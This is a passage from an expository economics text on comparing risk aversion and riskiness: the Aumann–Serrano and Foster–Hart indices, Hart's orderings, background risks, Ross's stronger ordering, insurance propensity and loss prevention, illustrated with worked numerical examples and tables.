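The requirement leaves many people unranked. The coefficient of someone with logarithmic utility takes every positive value as her wealth varies, so her range of coefficients overlaps everyone else's and she can't be ranked against anyone. The same is true of everyone with constant relative risk aversion. People with constant absolute risk aversion can all be ranked, as can people whose coefficients stay within separate bands, say 0.01 to 0.02 for Ben and 0.03 to 0.05 for Ann. For such people, the midpoint of the band is an index weakly consistent with acceptance, for any gamble and any levels of wealth.

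### The Aumann–Serrano index

Aumann and Serrano's main interest was in ranking gambles, and CARA agents are useful for this because their decisions don't depend on wealth. A CARA agent with coefficient ρ accepts a gamble g if E[exp(−ρg)] is at most 1. As ρ rises from zero, this expression starts at 1 and at first falls, because the gamble's average is positive. It eventually grows without limit, because a loss is possible. Since it is convex in ρ, it returns to 1 exactly once. Agents with coefficients below that point accept the gamble and those above it refuse. The index of riskiness R is the reciprocal of the cut-off:

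E[exp(−g/R)] = 1

For Gamble 1, the even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10, the cut-off is about 0.0166 and R is 60.2. For Gamble 2, the cut-off is about 0.0346 and R is 28.9. Gamble 1 is therefore riskier, even though its stakes are much smaller. This is because its possible gain is only slightly larger than its possible loss.

For a normal gamble, R is half the ratio of variance to mean, which gives the same ranking as the acceptance threshold of 2μ/σ². For the two running examples, that formula would give 60.5 for Gamble 1 and 67.2 for Gamble 2, the reverse of their ranking by R. The formula counts the chance of winning 200 as risk because it raises the variance, while R depends mostly on losses. For example, an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 1.1 has an R of 11.0. Raising the gain to 3 reduces R to 1.64, but no further increase can bring it below 1.44.

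Two axioms, duality and homogeneity, lead to this index. Duality requires that if Ann is uniformly more risk-averse than Ben and accepts the riskier of two gambles at some wealth, then Ben accepts the less risky one at that wealth. Homogeneity requires that doubling every outcome doubles the riskiness. Aumann and Serrano prove that R satisfies both axioms, and that any other index satisfying both is a multiple of R.

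To see why R satisfies duality, suppose Ann accepts the riskier gamble. A CARA agent whose coefficient equals her lowest is no more cautious than she is, so that agent accepts it too. Ann's lowest coefficient is therefore below that gamble's cut-off. Ben's highest coefficient is no higher than Ann's lowest, and the less risky gamble has a higher cut-off, so Ben accepts the less risky gamble.

An index that ranked gambles differently would violate the axiom. Suppose it rated Gamble 2 as riskier than Gamble 1, as the ratio of variance to mean does. A CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.03 accepts Gamble 2, and one with a coefficient of 0.02 refuses Gamble 1. The more risk-averse agent would then accept the gamble rated riskier, while the less risk-averse agent refused the gamble rated safer.

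Duality is a weak requirement because it applies only to people who are uniformly ranked. Aumann and Serrano regard this as its strength, but it also means that the axiom doesn't directly restrict the decisions of most pairs of people. For someone whose coefficient varies, R alone determines the decision only if the coefficient stays on one side of 1/R over all the wealth levels that the gamble could lead to. With logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100, Gamble 2 can take her no lower than 80. Her coefficient is highest there, at 0.0125, which is well below the cut-off of 0.0346, so she must accept. At a wealth of 25, the gamble could leave her coefficient on either side of the cut-off, so R alone doesn't determine her decision.

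*On Aumann and Serrano's Economic Index of Risk* (Li, 2013) uses this idea to weaken the condition for duality. It compares Ann's lowest coefficient with Ben's highest only over the wealth levels that their respective gambles can reach. Suppose both have logarithmic utility, and Ann has a wealth of 100 and Ben 150. Ann accepts Gamble 1, which could take her up to 112, where her coefficient is lowest, at 0.0089. Gamble 2 could take Ben down to 130, where his is highest, at 0.0077. Since his highest coefficient is below her lowest and Gamble 2 is less risky than Gamble 1, Ben must accept it, although neither is uniformly more risk-averse than the other.

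### The Foster–Hart measure

A person might also refuse gambles to avoid ruin, whatever her utility function. *An Operational Measure of Riskiness* (Foster and Hart, 2009) identifies a critical wealth for each gamble, below which accepting the gamble risks ruin.

If an agent with a wealth of 40 accepts Gamble 1, winning multiplies her wealth by 1.3 and losing multiplies it by 0.75, so one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.975. If she keeps accepting gambles in the same proportion to her wealth, wins and losses will be about equally frequent in the long run, and her wealth will shrink towards zero even though every gamble has a positive average. At a wealth of 60, the two factors are 1.2 and 0.833, and their product is 1. Above 60, the product exceeds 1 and her wealth tends to grow.

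The critical wealth is therefore the level at which the average change in the logarithm of wealth is zero:

E[log(1 + g/R)] = 0

The solution for an even chance of gaining G or losing L is GL/(G − L), which is 60 for Gamble 1 and 22.2 for Gamble 2. An agent with wealth of 22.2 who took Gamble 2 would end up with either ten times her wealth or a tenth of it.

Under this rule, any index that falls as wealth rises, such as 1/w, ranks people correctly. If everyone accepts exactly those gambles whose critical wealth is no higher than their own wealth, a richer person accepts everything that a poorer person accepts, so the index is weakly consistent with acceptance. A person with logarithmic utility makes the same decisions, because the equation is also her condition for indifference. This is why the agent with a wealth of 25 accepted Gamble 2 and would refuse Gamble 1. The rule makes no assumption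 about utility. It requires only that people refuse a gamble when their wealth is below its critical wealth, and someone with more wealth may still refuse for other reasons.

The Aumann–Serrano index and the Foster–Hart measure give similar values for Gamble 1. Schreiber (2012) shows that both reduce to the same index for short investments. They can differ greatly when a loss is large but unlikely. If Gamble 2 had only a 1 per cent chance of losing 20, its Aumann–Serrano riskiness would fall to 4.3. Its Foster–Hart riskiness would be just over 20, because a loss that exceeds an agent's wealth ruins her, however improbable it is.

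*The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* (Riedel and Hellmann, 2013) shows that the Foster–Hart equation has no solution for many continuous distributions, including many uniform ones. For example, suppose a gamble is equally likely to pay any amount between −100 and 200. At a wealth of 100, the average change in the logarithm of wealth is still positive, at about 0.10, and at any lower wealth the agent could end up in debt. Riedel and Hellmann extend the measure so that the riskiness of such a gamble equals its largest possible loss, here 100, and show that the extended measure still prevents bankruptcy when gambles are repeated forever. *A wealth-requirement axiomatization of riskiness* (Foster and Hart, 2013) later derived the original measure from axioms about the wealth that a gamble requires.

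### Comparing only uniform rejections

Acceptance dominance leaves most pairs of gambles unranked, because risk-averse agents disagree about which of the two to reject. Hart gives an example of two gambles with positive expected gains. Gamble A is an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10. Gamble B is a 2/3 chance of gaining 50 and a 1/3 chance of losing 20. An agent with utility ln(x) and wealth of 21 accepts A and rejects B, while an agent with utility −1/x and wealth of 39 rejects A and accepts B.

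Hart therefore counts a rejection as evidence of riskiness only if it holds over a range of decisions. One way is to fix the utility function and vary wealth. Gamble A is then at least as risky as gamble B if everyone who would reject B at all wealth levels would also reject A at all wealth levels. Another way is to fix wealth and vary the utility function. A is then at least as risky as B if, at every wealth level where everyone would reject B, everyone would also reject A. Both methods rank every pair of gambles. Varying wealth gives the same order as the Aumann–Serrano index, and varying utility gives the same order as the Foster–Hart measure.

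These results require restrictions on utility. Hart follows Arrow in assuming that absolute risk aversion never rises with wealth and relative risk aversion never falls. He also assumes that for every gamble there is some wealth at which the agent could afford the loss but would refuse the gamble. These assumptions imply that relative risk aversion is at least 1 everywhere, so logarithmic utility is the least risk-averse utility he allows.

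When utility varies and wealth is fixed, everyone else rejects any gamble that the logarithmic agent rejects. Rejection is therefore unanimous exactly when wealth is at or below the gamble's Foster–Hart riskiness.

When wealth varies instead, whether a person always rejects a gamble depends on the limit towards which her coefficient of absolute risk aversion falls as she gets richer. If this limit is at least 1/R, where R is the gamble's Aumann–Serrano index, her coefficient never falls below that cut-off and she rejects the gamble at every wealth. If the limit is lower, she accepts once she is rich enough. The limit is therefore a weakly consistent index of people for the decision to reject a gamble at every wealth.

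Making the orders complete loses information about individual choices. For a person with constant relative risk aversion, absolute risk aversion approaches zero as wealth grows, so she accepts any gamble with a positive average once she is rich enough. One order counts only refusals that hold at every wealth, and she never refuses such a gamble at every wealth, so her refusals don't affect the comparison. Under the other order, Gamble 1 is riskier than Gamble 2, but this implies nothing about who will accept either gamble at a wealth of 100, which is above the critical level for both.

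Hart's own pair of gambles shows that individual choices can contradict both orders.

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Serrano index | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Foster–Hart measure | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Utility ln(x), wealth 21 | accepts | rejects |
| Utility −1/x, wealth 39 | rejects | accepts |

The Aumann-Serrano and Foster-Hart measures rank the two gambles in opposite order of riskiness. The logarithmic agent accepts the gamble that is riskier by the Aumann-Serrano measure and rejects the other. The other agent makes the opposite choices, and so accepts the gamble that is riskier by the Foster-Hart measure.

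We can still infer something about an individual's decisions from the index if we allow her wealth to differ between them. Suppose an agent who meets Hart's assumptions rejects a gamble at some wealth. Hart shows that she also rejects any gamble with a higher Aumann–Serrano index once her wealth is lower by the largest loss of the safer gamble plus the largest gain of the riskier one. For Gambles 2 and 1, this is 20 + 12 = 32, so if she rejects Gamble 2 at a wealth of 100, she must reject Gamble 1 at 68.

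Hart considers this approach simpler than the duality axiom, which changes the person and the gamble at the same time and refers to the index it is meant to determine. He needs only one person at a time, but he has to assume that she becomes no more cautious as she gets richer.

### Choosing among indices

The people whom uniform risk aversion leaves unranked can often be ranked for a different kind of gamble. Schreiber (2013), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, considers decisions to put all of one's wealth into a security or none of it. Ann is then uniformly no less averse to relative risk than Ben if her lowest coefficient of relative risk aversion is at least his highest. This ranks everyone with constant relative risk aversion. If X is the factor by which the security multiplies wealth, its relative riskiness R solves

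E[X^(−1/R)] = 1

An agent with constant relative risk aversion γ is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a security when γ equals 1 + 1/R. For a security that is equally likely to gain 50 per cent or lose 20 per cent, this value of γ is about 2.96, whatever the agent's wealth. Schreiber notes that one security can be riskier than another in absolute terms but less risky in relative terms.

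In *Consistent Indices*, Shorrer proposes axioms for what makes an index a useful guide for people with different preferences, and derives a unique index for each of five kinds of decision. The axioms lead to the Aumann–Serrano index for additive gambles, Schreiber's index for gambles that multiply wealth, and a generalized Sharpe ratio for choosing a portfolio. The other two indices measure the delay in an investment's cash flows and the appeal of buying information.

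In *A critical look at the Aumann-Serrano and Foster-Hart measures of riskiness* (2022), Chew and Sagi object to using either measure as a general guide to choice. They show that choosing between gambles by their average payoff and either measure of riskiness violates expected-utility theory. Such choices are also generally inconsistent with the best portfolios for the investors Hart's assumptions describe. If one extends Hart's argument to people who don't maximize expected utility, a measure that meets his other requirements need not exist.

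Aumann and Serrano give an example of the conflict with expected utility. One gamble is an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 3. The other gains 15 with probability 1/8 and loses 1 otherwise. Both have an average of 1, and their Aumann–Serrano riskiness indices are 7.7 and 9.2, so any rule that used only average and riskiness would favour the even chance. But a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.5 who had to take one of them would choose the other gamble. Its certainty equivalent is about −0.7, against −1.7 for the even chance, because he gives little weight to either gain and would rather risk losing 1 than 3.

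## Agents who carry other risks

Pratt's theorem compares agents who know exactly how much they own before they face a gamble, but few people do. Someone deciding whether to insure a car may also own shares that could fall and work for a firm that could close. These are background risks, which she carries whatever she decides about the car. They can change how cautious she is and which of two people is more cautious.

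### Independent background risks

Suppose first that the background risk b is independent of the gamble g. The agent judges the gamble by E[u(w + b + g)]. Averaging over b gives her a new utility function for the gamble alone:

v(x) = E[u(w + b + x)]

Pratt's theorem applies to v as it does to u. The coefficient of v is

−v''(x)/v'(x) = −E[u''(w + b + x)] / E[u'(w + b + x)]

This is an average of her ordinary coefficients at the wealth levels that b could lead to. The weight on each coefficient is the probability of that wealth level times her marginal utility there, so poor outcomes count for more than rich ones.

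For a CARA agent, every coefficient in the average is ρ, so an independent background risk does not change her risk aversion. But suppose a logarithmic agent's wealth is 50 or 150 with equal chances, instead of 100 for sure. Her coefficients at those levels are 0.02 and 0.0067, and the first gets three times the weight of the second, so her overall coefficient rises from 0.01 to 0.0167. Her premium for Gamble 1, the even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10, rises from 0.60 to just over 1.00. The gamble's average gain is 1, so she narrowly refuses it, though she would accept it if her wealth were a sure 100.

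A CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.012 has a premium of 0.72 for Gamble 1 in both situations. He is more cautious than the logarithmic agent when her wealth is certain and less cautious when it isn't. An index based only on her utility function and average wealth would not reflect this reversal.

In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) studied when this extra caution is guaranteed. They call an agent risk vulnerable if any unfair background risk makes her more risk-averse towards every other independent risk. Equivalently, an unfair background risk never makes an undesirable independent risk desirable to her. Such an agent also invests less in risky assets when she has to carry an unfair risk.

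Miles Kimball's *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) gives a condition that is easier to check and guarantees even more. It requires both absolute risk aversion, −u''/u', and absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', to fall with wealth. Logarithmic utility meets the condition because the two ratios are 1/x and 2/x at wealth x.

Suppose Ann and Ben have the same random wealth, and Ann's coefficient of absolute risk aversion is higher than Ben's at every wealth level. Romer and colleagues proved that Ann would still pay a higher premium than Ben to avoid any risk independent of that wealth, provided that absolute risk aversion does not increase with wealth for at least one of them.

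The reason is that Ann's average puts more weight on poor outcomes than Ben's does. She is more risk-averse in Pratt's sense, so the ratio of her marginal utility to his falls as wealth rises. If Ben's coefficient never rises with wealth, giving him Ann's weights cannot lower his average, and giving him her coefficients as well raises it further. If instead Ann's coefficient never rises with wealth, the same argument works with the two steps in the opposite order.

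If both coefficients rise with wealth, the extra weight falls on outcomes where Ann's coefficient is low. *The measure of risk aversion* (Jargalsaikhan, 2010) reproduces the counterexample from the 1981 paper. For wealth x between 0 and 1, Ann's utility is x − x²/2 and Ben's is x − x¹¹/22. Her coefficient is higher than his throughout this range. Both have wealth of either 0.01 or 0.99, with equal probability.

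| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient at 0.01 | 1.01 | almost 0 |
| Coefficient at 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Weight on the poor outcome | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Coefficient with the background risk | 2.00 | 2.95 |

Ann's coefficient of 100 hardly affects her behaviour, because at a wealth of 0.99 she has almost no use for more money. For a small enough independent gamble, Ben's premium is nearly 50% larger than hers.

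This exception may matter little, since most economists think that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. However, the theorem also requires independence, and many risks are related to the rest of a person's wealth.

### A risk that arises only when the agent is rich

Let Ann and Ben be CARA agents with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01. Ann has the higher premium for every gamble, with or without an independent background risk, so the two have been easy to rank so far. Now suppose that each has a wealth of 0 or 200, with equal chances, and faces a further fair risk that adds or subtracts 10 only if wealth is 200. How much would each pay in advance to remove the further risk?

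The premium π solves

½u(−π) + ½u(200 − π) = ½u(0) + ¼u(190) + ¼u(210)

Expanding both sides as in Pratt's approximation gives

π ≈ 50 × (−u''(200)) / (u'(0) + u'(200))

where 50 is half the variance of the further risk. This is about 0.018 for Ann and 0.060 for Ben, so the more risk-averse agent pays less than a third as much.

The reason is that Ann and Ben pay the premium before they know whether they will be rich or poor, as the HET Website explains. They benefit only in the rich state but pay in both. In the rich state, removing the risk is worth about 1 unit of money to Ann and 0.5 to Ben, which is the usual ranking. However, a unit of money in the poor state is worth 54.6 times as much to Ann as a unit in the rich state, and only 7.4 times as much to Ben. Each unit of premium therefore costs Ann the equivalent of 55.6 units in the rich state, and Ben 8.4. Dividing the benefit by the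 cost again gives 0.018 for Ann and 0.060 for Ben.

If the premium were due only in the rich state, Ann would pay 0.99 and Ben 0.50, so Ann does dislike the risk more than Ben. But she also dislikes giving up money when she might be poor, and here that dislike is stronger than her dislike of the risk.

Whether the ranking reverses depends on how far apart the two states are. In the next table, the poor state is always 0 and the further risk is always plus or minus 10.

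| Wealth in the rich state | Ann's premium | Ben's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 88 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.060 |

The more risk-averse person can also invest more in a risky asset. Suppose that Ann and Ben again have 0 or 200, and that each unit of an asset pays 0.05 in both states, plus or minus a further 10 in the rich state. Ann would buy about 1.37 units and Ben 0.42. She values the small payment in the poor state so highly that she accepts more than three times as much risk to get it.

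For these two agents, ρ is no longer a consistent index of either premiums or allocations once the domain includes risks that depend on their other wealth, even though the further risk is fair at each level of wealth and therefore uncorrelated with it.

### Ross's ordering

Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow–Pratt measures are generally too weak for comparing risky situations, and proposed a stricter ordering. Write u_A and u_B for Ann's and Ben's utilities as functions of total wealth. Ann is more risk-averse in Ross's sense if

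−u_A''(x) / u_A'(y) ≥ −u_B''(x) / u_B'(y) for every x and y

Ross's condition must hold for every pair of wealth levels x and y, because a person may face a risk at one level, x, but bear much of the cost of removing it at another, y. Pratt's condition is the special case in which x and y are equal.

For agents with smooth, increasing and strictly concave utility, three statements are equivalent.

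1. There is a positive number λ such that u_A''(x)/u_B''(x) ≥ λ ≥ u_A'(y)/u_B'(y) for every x and y.
2. Ann's utility is a multiple of Ben's plus a function that never rises and is concave: u_A = λu_B + G.
3. Ann's premium is at least as high as Ben's for removing any risk that is fair at each level of their other wealth, whatever that wealth is.

The first statement is Ross's inequality rearranged, with λ separating the two ratios. The second follows from setting G = u_A − λu_B, because the right-hand inequality then gives G′ ≤ 0 and the left-hand one gives G″ ≤ 0.

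To get from the second statement to the third, let W be random wealth and e a risk whose average is zero at each value of W. Each agent's premium satisfies E[u(W − π)] = E[u(W + e)]. Then

E[u_A(W − π_A)] = λE[u_B(W + e)] + E[G(W + e)]

≤ λE[u_B(W − π_B)] + E[G(W)]

≤ λE[u_B(W − π_B)] + E[G(W − π_B)] = E[u_A(W − π_B)]

The first inequality follows from the definition of Ben's premium and the concavity of G, since adding a fair risk cannot raise the average of a concave function. The second holds because G never rises with wealth, so paying a premium cannot lower G. Ann is therefore at least as well off after paying Ben's premium as after paying her own, so her premium is at least as high as his.

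The two-state example shows why no condition weaker than Ross's guarantees that Ann pays at least as much as Ben. If the rich state is very unlikely, the agent almost certainly pays the premium when poor. Her premium is then nearly proportional to −u''(x)/u'(y), where x is her wealth in the rich state and y is her wealth in the poor one. If Ross's inequality fails for some pair x and y, we can set wealth in the two states to those values and make the rich state unlikely enough that Ann pays less than Ben to avoid some small risk.

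In Ross's version of this result, the agent pays the same amount in every state. Machina and Neilson (1987), in *The Ross Characterization of Risk Aversion*, strengthened the result by letting the payment vary between states, so that it could be higher when the agent is rich, for example. According to Liu and Neilson (2017), in *Alternative Approaches to Comparative nth-Degree Risk Aversion*, an agent who is more risk-averse in Ross's sense will accept a higher level of payments however they vary between states, as long as no payment is negative.

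### How few agents the ordering ranks

For the CARA agents with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio of second derivatives is 4exp(−0.01x) and the ratio of first derivatives is 2exp(−0.01y). Over wealth levels from 0 to L, the lowest value of the first ratio is 4exp(−0.01L), at L, and the highest value of the second is 2, at 0. Some λ separates the ratios only if 4exp(−0.01L) is at least 2, so L can be at most (ln 2)/0.01, or about 69.

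Ross's ordering therefore ranks Ann above Ben only if all their possible wealth levels lie within 69 of each other. In the two-state table, where the states are equally likely, the ranking reversed when the gap between them passed 88. With a 10 per cent chance of the rich state, it would reverse at a gap of about 72, and that gap approaches 69 as the chance approaches zero.

For agents with constant relative risk aversion, a similar limit applies to the ratio of the highest possible wealth to the lowest. If Ann's relative risk aversion is 2 and Ben's is 1, Ross's ordering ranks them only when that ratio is no more than 2. A year of unemployment or a rise in house prices could take a household outside that range.

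More generally, suppose Ben's marginal utility approaches zero as his wealth grows without limit, as it does with logarithmic and CARA utility. Jargalsaikhan points out that nobody with different preferences can then be more risk-averse than Ben in Ross's sense at all wealth levels. If Ann's preferences differed from Ben's, the slope of G would have to be negative somewhere, and because G is concave, it would stay at least that negative at all higher wealth levels. Eventually it would outweigh λ times Ben's marginal utility, and Ann would prefer less money to more.

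The ordering does rank some pairs of people everywhere. If Ann's utility is x − 100exp(−0.01x) and Ben's is x − 50exp(−0.01x), then u_A equals 2u_B − x, which has the required form. In the two-state example with wealth of 0 or 200, Ann would pay about 0.022 and Ben 0.013. But the value of an extra unit of money never falls below a fixed amount for either of them, and both are almost indifferent to risk once they are rich enough.

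Ross's ordering can also compare one person with herself at a different wealth. For her to be more risk-averse when poorer in this stronger sense, her absolute prudence at every wealth level must be at least as high as her absolute risk aversion at every other level. Logarithmic utility fails this test when the wealth levels differ by more than a factor of two. Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has an equal chance of having 10 or 200, and faces a risk of plus or minus 10 only at 200. She would pay about 0.012 to remove the risk. If she received a sure 100, giving her 110 or 300, she would pay about 0.045, although her absolute risk aversion would be lower in both states.

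This does not seem strange, since she pays more because she can now afford the premium in the poor state. Pratt (1990), in *The Logic of Partial-Risk Aversion*, objected similarly to Ross's ordering as a whole. He argued that some reversals between people are natural, and that forbidding them has "peculiar and undesirable properties". He also simplified Ross's conditions and proved that they are necessary for results about portfolios in which the agent can avoid only part of the risk. But he took this as evidence that such results require strong conditions, and did not accept that greater risk aversion naturally implies the results.

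Pratt's objection seems right as a matter of definition, because Ann's lower premium in the two-state example comes from her strong aversion to being poor, which is itself a form of risk aversion. But anyone predicting insurance purchases or investments still needs to know when the ranking holds, and Ross's condition is the exact answer to that question.

### Portfolios without a safe asset

Ross applied his ordering to the trade-off between risk and return. Suppose an agent already holds a risky position and can exchange it for one with a higher return and an additional fair risk. Ross's ordering guarantees that if Ben refuses the exchange, Ann will too, as one would expect of the more risk-averse person. Pratt's ordering doesn't guarantee this. In the formula u_A = λu_B + G, the exchange doesn't raise the average of λu_B, because Ben refuses it. It doesn't raise the average of G either,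 because the higher return can only lower G and the additional risk can only lower its average.

The same reasoning applies to dividing one's wealth between two risky assets when no safe asset is available. The safer asset is then a background risk that the agent cannot avoid. If x is its return and z is the extra return on the riskier asset, an agent who puts a share α into the riskier asset ends up with x + αz for each unit invested. In Ross's counterexample, x is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. Ben does best by putting a quarter of his wealth into the riskier asset. The table gives marginal utilities at that allocation. They fit Pratt's ordering because the ratio of Ann's to Ben's never rises with wealth.

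| x | z | Final wealth | Ben's marginal utility | Ann's marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 4 | 40 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 30 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

When the safer asset pays 0, holding slightly more of the riskier one is good for Ben on balance (+2), because 2 × 3 exceeds 4. When the safer asset pays 1, holding more of the riskier one is bad for him (−2), because he has no use for a further gain but would mind the loss. The two effects cancel. Ann cares most about the cases in which the safer asset pays 0, and the riskier asset is a good bet in those cases. For her the effects are +20 and −2, so she wants to hold more of the riskier asset than Ben does.

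The two returns are independent here, so by the theorem of Romer and colleagues, such a reversal can happen only if both agents' risk aversion rises with wealth over some range. When the returns are not independent, a reversal can happen even with CARA agents, as with the asset that pays 0.05 in both states.

If Ann is more risk-averse than Ben in Ross's sense, she never holds more of the riskier asset than he does, provided that the riskier asset's average extra return is at least zero whatever the safer one pays. At Ben's best allocation β, his first-order condition makes the λu_B term in Ann's utility contribute zero, so holding slightly more changes her expected utility at the rate E[G'(x + βz)z]. This average cannot be positive, because G' is never positive and, for any given x, is at least as negative when z is a gain as when it is a loss.

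### Full and partial insurance

The difference between Pratt's and Ross's orderings is easiest to observe in insurance. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, show that each ordering corresponds exactly to a willingness to buy a different kind of policy.

They compare an insurance policy with another contract that has the same probabilities of the same payments but makes them in different circumstances. In one of their examples, excess rain ruins one farmer's wine grapes and drought ruins another's rice. If the two kinds of weather are equally likely, a contract that pays out after excess rain has the same distribution of payments as one that pays out after drought. But the first insures the grape grower and the second insures the rice farmer. The amount a farmer would pay to exchange the wrong contract for the right one measures her desire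 for insurance, separately from how generous the contract is.

Ann is more inclined to insure fully than Ben if she would always pay at least as much as he would for such an exchange when the right contract removes all of the risk. This is equivalent to her being more risk-averse in Yaari's sense, which for expected-utility agents is Pratt's ordering. She is more inclined to insure partly if the same is true of policies that cover only some of the loss, which is equivalent to Ross's ordering. Policies that cover a fixed proportion of the loss give the same ordering of agents as policies that cover all of it between a deductible and a limit. These results also hold for many preferences outside expected utility.

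The CARA agents with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 can illustrate how the two kinds of insurance differ. Suppose each agent has 210 and faces a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it, a 25 per cent chance of losing 20 and a 25 per cent chance of losing nothing. One contract covers losses up to a limit of 20, so it pays 20 after either loss. The other pays 20 after the total loss or no loss, but nothing after the small loss. Each contract has a 75 per cent chance of paying 20.

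| Outcome | Probability | Wealth with the policy | Wealth with the other contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 210 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Loses 20 | 25% | 210 | 190 |
| Loses nothing | 25% | 210 | 230 |

The policy removes a risk of plus or minus 20 that the agent faces only if the total loss does not occur. Ben would pay 0.26 for the exchange and Ann only 0.09, but Ann would pay more than Ben if the policy covered every loss in full. Many textbook examples assume full cover, whereas health policies often cover a proportion of the cost and property policies often have deductibles and limits. A person's Arrow–Pratt coefficient is therefore a less reliable guide to what they would pay for the insurance people actually buy than to what they would pay for full cover.

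### Fallbacks preserve the ranking

A fallback such as bankruptcy protection always makes an agent less risk-averse, but it does not complicate comparisons between agents as a background risk does. Curello and colleagues prove that it preserves Pratt's ranking of agents, however their risk aversion varies with wealth.

Suppose the fallback gives the agent a total wealth of K, which is random and independent of the gamble, and let F(x) be the probability that K is no higher than x. If the gamble leaves her with x, this is the probability that she doesn't use the fallback, so her marginal utility at x becomes u'(x)F(x). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives her new coefficient:

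−u''(x)/u'(x) − F'(x)/F(x)

The second term depends only on the fallback, so if Ann and Ben have the same fallback, the term lowers both their coefficients by the same amount at each wealth level. Ann is therefore more risk-averse with the fallback exactly when she is more risk-averse without it. For one family of distributions, F'/F is constant. If it is 0.005, CARA agents with coefficients of 0.02 and 0.01 behave as if their coefficients were 0.015 and 0.005.

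A background risk works differently because it mixes marginal utilities from several wealth levels, with weights that depend on the agent. The same background risk can therefore affect two people by different amounts. It can make a person more or less risk-averse, depending on her utility function. Adding a background risk is one way of replacing each possible outcome with a lottery. Curello and colleagues prove that, of all such replacements, only those equivalent to adding a fallback make every agent less risk-averse.

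They also show the converse, that under mild conditions a fallback can explain any reduction in risk aversion. Someone who behaves like a CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.005 might be Ben with a modest fallback, or Ann with a better one, for which F'/F is 0.015. An observer who sees just the person's choices can infer only that their underlying risk aversion is at least 0.005.

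## Prevention and portfolios of several assets

Pratt's theorem covers pricing a gamble and investing in a single asset. People also make other decisions about risk, such as whether to service their brakes, whether to fit a burglar alarm and how to divide their savings among many assets. For many such decisions, we can use a simple test to determine whether the more risk-averse of two agents will always be more cautious. From here on, we assume that agents carry no background risks.

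### A test for new decisions

Suppose an agent chooses a number x, such as an amount to invest or to spend on safety, and her final wealth W depends on x and on chance. Raising x slightly changes W by W_x, which may be positive in some outcomes and negative in others. If W_x is negative in the outcomes that leave her poorer and positive in those that leave her richer, changing sign only once as W rises, a more risk-averse agent chooses a lower x. If W_x instead changes once from positive to negative as W rises, she chooses a higher x.

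The reason is the same as for investment in Pratt's theorem, with W_x in place of the gamble. Let Ann be more risk-averse than Ben, so that u_A = T(u_B) for an increasing, concave T. At Ben's best x,

E[u_B'(W) W_x] = 0

Ann's expression at the same x has an extra weight T' on each outcome, and this weight never rises with wealth. The extra weight on every harm is therefore at least as large as on any benefit, so her expression cannot be positive. If her expected utility has a single peak in x, her best choice is no higher than his.

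The test goes back to Diamond and Stiglitz's *Increases in risk and in risk aversion* (working paper, 1973; journal version, 1974). Raising x slightly above Ben's best choice leaves his average utility unchanged but spreads his possible utilities further apart, which anyone more risk-averse than Ben dislikes.

A single switch is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition depends on the running total of the terms of Ben's first-order condition, each multiplied by its probability and added in order from the worst outcome. If the total is never positive, every agent who is more risk-averse than Ben wants no more of x than he does. If it is positive at some point, some more risk-averse agent wants more. Later work generalized such results. Jewitt's *Choosing Between Risky Prospects* (1989) characterizes the families of gambles from which more risk-tolerant people always choose one higher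 in the order, and Athey's *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998) looks for the weakest pairs of assumptions, one about payoffs and one about probabilities, that give a definite prediction.

### Three decisions that pass

Investment in one risky asset satisfies the condition. An investor who holds x units of a gamble g has final wealth w + xg, so W_x = g, which is negative in the bad outcomes and positive in the good ones.

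Risk aversion also ranks choices of proportional insurance, but in the opposite direction. If an agent with initial wealth w insures a share x of a random loss L, and full cover costs P, her final wealth is w − L + x(L − P). More cover raises her wealth when the loss is larger than P and lowers it when the loss is smaller, so the more risk-averse agent buys more.

A sprinkler system or a seat belt makes a loss smaller if it happens. It costs money in every outcome, so it is worth buying only if it saves more than it costs in the bad outcome. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of losing 80, and can spend 8 to reduce the possible loss to 70. The spending raises average final wealth from 28 to 29, so a risk-neutral agent pays. An agent with logarithmic utility gains more, because the spending raises the sure amount she would accept in place of her risky wealth from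 23.5 to 25.4.

This result assumes that the sprinklers work. If they may fail, the worst outcome is a fire in which they do. Spending more on them leaves the person worse off in that outcome and when there is no fire, and better off only when there is a fire and the sprinklers work. Courbage, Rey and Treich explain in *Prevention and precaution* that a more risk-averse person may then spend less, to improve the worst outcome. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not overturn the result in this way.

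### Making a loss less likely

In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which is spending that reduces the size of a loss, from self-protection, which is spending that reduces its probability. Plainer names for these are loss reduction and loss prevention. Stronger locks are loss prevention because they make a burglary less likely but don't change what a burglar would take.

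Suppose the agent with wealth of 100 and a possible loss of 80 can pay 8 to cut the probability of the loss from 0.90 to 0.78. There are three cases.

| | Probability | Wealth if she doesn't pay | Wealth if she pays | Effect on average wealth | Effect on expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss either way | 0.78 | 20 | 12 | −6.24 | −0.398 |
| Paying averts the loss | 0.12 | 20 | 92 | +8.64 | +0.183 |
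| No loss either way | 0.10 | 100 | 92 | −0.80 | −0.008 |
| Total | 1 | 28 on average | 29.6 on average | +1.60 | −0.224 |

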